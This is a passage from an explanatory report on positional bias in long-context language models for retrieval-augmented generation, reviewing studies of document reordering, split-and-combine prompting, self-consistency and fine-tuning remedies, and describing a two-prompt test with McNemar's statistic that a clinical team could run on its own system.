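AttnRank beat random order by about 2 points on average. It beat simply putting the most relevant document last by 1.2 points on the first set and 0.2 on the second. InternLM3 did best on both sets when the most relevant document came first, an order not included in the table.

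Even the gain over random order may not carry over to other searches. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, measured each model's accuracy by position, then put the top-ranked search results in the positions where that model scored best. On 1,500 questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.7 per cent with this order and 71.0 with a random one, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 74.3 and 74.6. None of the orders they tried differed significantly from random.

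They attribute this to search programs ranking misleading passages highly too. For more than 60 per cent of questions, the top ten results from the better search programs included at least one passage that lacked the answer but was very likely to lead the model to give one anyway. Moving the top results to the best positions therefore moves these passages there too. In a five-passage prompt, adding one misleading passage lowered Qwen's accuracy by about 6 points, whereas moving the relevant passage from the best position to the worst lowered it by 3.7. Removing misleading passages would probably help more than reordering.

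### Keeping the original order

Sorting many passages from one long document by relevance can separate parts of a connected account. Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) tested a simple alternative in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*. They split each document into passages of up to 100 tokens, retrieved the most relevant ones, and put them back in their original order.

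GPT-4o answered 93.1 per cent of 229 questions about very long documents correctly when given 30,000 tokens of retrieved passages in their original order. When passages chosen in the same way were sorted by relevance, it scored 87.8 per cent, a difference of about 12 questions. Keeping the original order also beat two systems that were more elaborate, one of which adds summaries to the text it searches. For documents short enough to include whole, using the full text worked best.

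This result is compatible with AttnRank's gains because AttnRank rearranged five documents, whereas 30,000 tokens hold about 300 short passages, whose order carries much more of the meaning. In a patient's record, a note saying "stopped because of the rash" makes little sense before the note recording the drug's start, so date order is the natural choice. A set of papers has no such order, but software can at least keep each paper's passages together and in page order. Laitenberger and colleagues tested only questions about single documents, so the benefit for a set of papers is unproven.

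### Reading papers in separate calls

Splitting the documents into small groups shortens each prompt, so fewer documents are far from its start or end. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) used this idea in BriefContext, a medical question-answering system described in *A MapReduce Approach to Effectively Utilize Long Context Information*. The system retrieves research abstracts and textbook passages, then checks whether splitting them seems worthwhile. If so, the language model processes each group in a separate call and extracts anything relevant, or reports that it found nothing. A final call combines the extracts into an answer.

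The researchers tested splitting on 105 research questions, moving the gold document through five positions. With 16 documents, splitting raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's average accuracy from 52.0 to 58.9 per cent and Mixtral's from 56.4 to 60.0. With eight documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 6 points and Mixtral less than 1. Splitting sometimes helped even when the gold document was first or last, so some of the benefit probably came from the shorter prompts rather than from reducing position loss.

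On larger sets of questions with documents in ordinary search order, three models scored 2 to 3 points higher with BriefContext than with a single prompt, and Llama 2 70B scored 11 points higher. The single-prompt scores came from another team's published benchmark, so other differences between the systems may have contributed to the gains. Specialists also compared answers to 48 open-ended questions. They rated BriefContext better on 14, worse on 6 and the same on 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

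Splitting eight documents raised the average input from 3,066 to 5,497 tokens per question. To avoid this increase on every question, BriefContext compares the rankings from two search methods and splits the documents only when the rankings disagree. This check caught 93 per cent of cases in which the gold document ranked below third, but half of its warnings were false alarms. A low rank is also only a rough sign that the model will answer wrongly.

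Answers from the groups conflicted in 530 cases, and the final answer was correct in 396 of them. One of the failures involved a question about whether specialty drugs are worth their price. The gold document supported "yes", but irrelevant papers in another group led to an answer of "uncertain", which became the final answer.

### What separate readings miss

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate the losses from splitting into three factors:

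share of the ideal score kept = T × C × R

*T* is the share of the ideal score left after dividing the task, even if every later step is perfect. *C* is the share left after combining the partial answers, and *R* is the share left after errors in the separate readings. If the three are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90, they multiply to 77 per cent of the ideal score. A single long prompt would be better if it kept more than that.

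In tests on six tasks with 128,000 tokens of text, splitting the text into pieces matched or beat the strongest single-prompt result on five. It did worse at inferring a character from dialogue, where the clues were spread through the text. Letting neighbouring pieces overlap by 1,000 tokens made little difference, but the size of the pieces mattered more. On one set of questions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.63 with pieces of 16,000 tokens and 0.55 with pieces of 2,000. Trying each size on five documents was enough to find the better one.

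The instructions for each call also have to suit the final question. Suppose a doctor wants the second-highest creatinine result in a record. One half of the record contains 90, 140 and 180, and the other contains 100, 110 and 160. If each call returns only its own second-highest value, the final call receives 140 and 110 but not the correct answer, 160. Each call needs to return its two highest values.

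When a reviewer compares trials, it is harder to know in advance what each call should return. One trial may count any bruise as bleeding, while another counts only bleeding that requires a transfusion. If separate calls return rates of 9 and 3 per cent without these definitions, the final call could report a threefold difference between the drugs. Two papers may also describe some of the same patients, and separate calls would count those patients twice.

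A reviewer can reduce this risk by having the model fill in the same form in every call, with the outcome's definition, the dose, the length of follow-up, and where and when the trial recruited patients. The reviewer can then put papers that seem to disagree into one prompt. Doing this for every pair of 20 papers would take 190 prompts, with each paper processed 19 times, so it makes sense only for the disagreements that matter.

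### Asking the same prompt again

Another use for extra calls is self-consistency, which means sampling several answers to the same prompt and choosing the most common one. This works when the errors are independent. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, a majority of nine independent answers will be right 73 per cent of the time. The extra answers don't help if the model misses the same passage all nine times.

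Byerly and Khashabi (2024), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short!*, took eight samples per prompt from eight models on seven sets of long-document tasks. They chose the final answer by vote or, for open-ended answers, had another model pick the best sample. Accuracy or quality improved significantly over a single answer in only 3 of the 56 combinations of model and task set. Some of the losses may be unrelated to position, because the samples were generated with deliberate randomness and the single answers were not.

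Their controlled test is better evidence of a shared position bias. Models had to name the one document out of 30 that contained the answer. When that document was at the end, all eight samples were wrong in nearly 60 per cent of cases. In a related test that asked for the answer itself, doubling the number of samples to 16 added less than 1 point. Shuffling the documents before each sample might make the errors less alike, but these experiments used the same order for every sample.

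### Training the model on its own best answers

Attention calibration adjusts a model's attention while it answers, but training can change the model permanently. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*, used a model's answers from a favourable position to train it for the others. They put the gold document first and recorded the model's answer, along with the probabilities it gave to possible tokens at each step. They then moved the gold document elsewhere and adjusted the model's weights to reduce

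KL(original model with gold first ‖ trained model with gold elsewhere)

KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and is zero when they match. The training gave more weight to positions where the mismatch was larger. A second term discouraged the model from losing accuracy at the first position. Training didn't change the causal mask or position encoding, but afterward the model's attention followed the gold document more closely as the document's position changed.

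The table shows percentage accuracy with 20 documents, before and after training, on the same kind of Google-search questions that Liu and colleagues used.

| Model | Gold 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 72.5 → 70.5 | 62.3 → 70.7 | 60.7 → 71.3 | 63.9 → 71.9 | 64.9 → 73.3 | 11.8 → 2.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 73.6 → 69.9 | 57.3 → 67.3 | 56.9 → 68.1 | 57.3 → 69.1 | 60.9 → 67.5 | 16.7 → 2.6 |

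Both models improved greatly in the middle and lost 2 to 4 points at the start. Without the second term, Qwen's score at the start would have dropped to 64.5. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the gap on 30 documents fell from 7.0 points to 3.8. Mistral, which was trained on 20 documents, also improved on longer prompts, and its gap on 50 documents fell from 17.8 points to 3.0.

For questions that require two documents, Wang and colleagues placed both documents together at the end of the list, then trained models on the reasoning the models wrote with that arrangement. On one set of these questions, the gap between Qwen2.5-7B's scores with the best and worst document arrangements fell from 11.6 points to 4.8.

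Mistral needed only 250 training examples to reach about 70 per cent on the search questions, but a hospital could use this method only with a model whose weights it can change. The method also copies any mistakes the model makes when the gold document is first. Even the 50-document prompts had about 8,000 tokens, less than the length of one and a half average CareMedEval articles, and none of the tests used medical text.

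### When a remedy makes things worse

A remedy that works for one model can make a closely related model perform worse. In *What Works for 'Lost-in-the-Middle' in LLMs?*, Gupte, Dixit and colleagues (2025) tested remedies on GM-Extract, a benchmark they built from 92 control variables used at General Motors. The models had to find one variable among 22 or 25 short documents, each written as either a structured list or a paragraph containing the same information.

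The researchers tried rescaling the position encoding, scaling one component of the model's internal state, and training on examples with the answer in many positions. They tested Llama 2 7B and Vicuna-7B, a version of Llama 2 further trained on conversations. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the right variable.

| Model and format | No remedy | Rescaled positions | Scaled internal state | Extra training |
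|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, list | 53 | 60 | 65 | 59 |
| Vicuna, paragraph | 72 | 77 | 71 | 87 |
| Llama 2, list | 64 | 55 | 54 | 47 |
| Llama 2, paragraph | 79 | 74 | 71 | 54 |

Vicuna usually improved, but the best remedy depended on the format. Llama 2 got worse with every remedy. In the list format, its accuracy at identifying which document contained the variable fell from 24 per cent to 2 per cent after the extra training. The experiment used only ten questions, each run 50 times per position, so the exact percentages may not hold for other questions. Still, a hospital should not assume that a published gain will carry over to its own model and documents.

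Replacing the model helped more than most of these remedies. Llama 3.1 8B, which has a 128,000-token window, found the right variable 98 per cent of the time in the list format. It named the right document 96 per cent of the time, but this fell to 84 per cent when the prompt grew from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

### A test with two prompts per question

A clinical team can check its own system by asking each question twice, once with the paper that contains the answer placed first and once with it in the middle. The order of the other papers, the question, the instructions and the settings should stay the same. Each prompt needs a new conversation so that the first answer cannot influence the second. The software must also send every paper in full and in the chosen order. A chat application that retrieves passages may instead send excerpts in a different order.

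The questions should resemble real work and ask about facts that the gold paper states only once, such as a rare side effect. The team should check that the model can answer from the gold paper alone, that it cannot answer with no papers, and that no other paper in the set contains the answer.

The distractors should come from the team's usual search, because random papers could make a system look safer than it is. Zhang and colleagues put the gold document in the middle of 16, and all four of their models did better when the other documents were random than when they were search results.

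The person marking the answers should not know which prompt produced them. Suppose a team tests two models on 200 questions:

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both positions | 140 | 150 |
| Right only at the start | 24 | 12 |
| Right only in the middle | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong in both positions | 26 | 32 |
| Accuracy at the start | 82% | 81% |
| Accuracy in the middle | 75% | 78% |

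If position made no difference, about half of the questions with different results should favour the start. McNemar's test measures how far the counts depart from an even split. With *b* questions right only at the start and *c* right only in the middle, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

For model A, the test statistic is 14² / 34 = 5.8, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. A difference this large would be unusual if position had no effect. For model B, the statistic is 6² / 18 = 2.0, with a p-value of about 0.16. An exact test is safer with so few disagreements, and it gives p-values of 0.02 for A and 0.24 for B.

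Model B has not passed the test, because the 95 per cent interval for its 3-point gap runs from about −1 to 7 points. With 200 questions and as many disagreements as model A had, a team has a good chance of detecting a gap of 8 points or more, but will often miss a smaller one. Questions about the same paper are not independent, so using many gold papers is better than asking many questions about a few. Running a sample of identical prompts twice shows how many answers change even when the gold paper stays in the same position.

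### What to record

The result applies to one system at one prompt length, so the team should record the exact model version, the settings, the number of tokens in each prompt and the share of the context window filled. Veseli and colleagues found that the weak spot moved from the middle to the start as the window filled, so a team that uses nearly full prompts should add a third version with the gold paper last. The team should decide before the test which comparison matters most.

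The team should count omissions separately from errors, because an answer that lists three of the four cases of liver damage in a paper may contain no false statements. For questions with several facts, the team should record how many the model found in each position. For single facts, it should record whether the model gave a wrong answer or said that the papers did not report one. A wrong figure taken from another paper points to a problem with distractors, while "not reported" suggests that the model missed the passage.

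The team can then use the same questions to test a remedy. They should check accuracy in the worst position as well as the gap between the best and worst positions, because a remedy can close the gap just by lowering accuracy in the best position.
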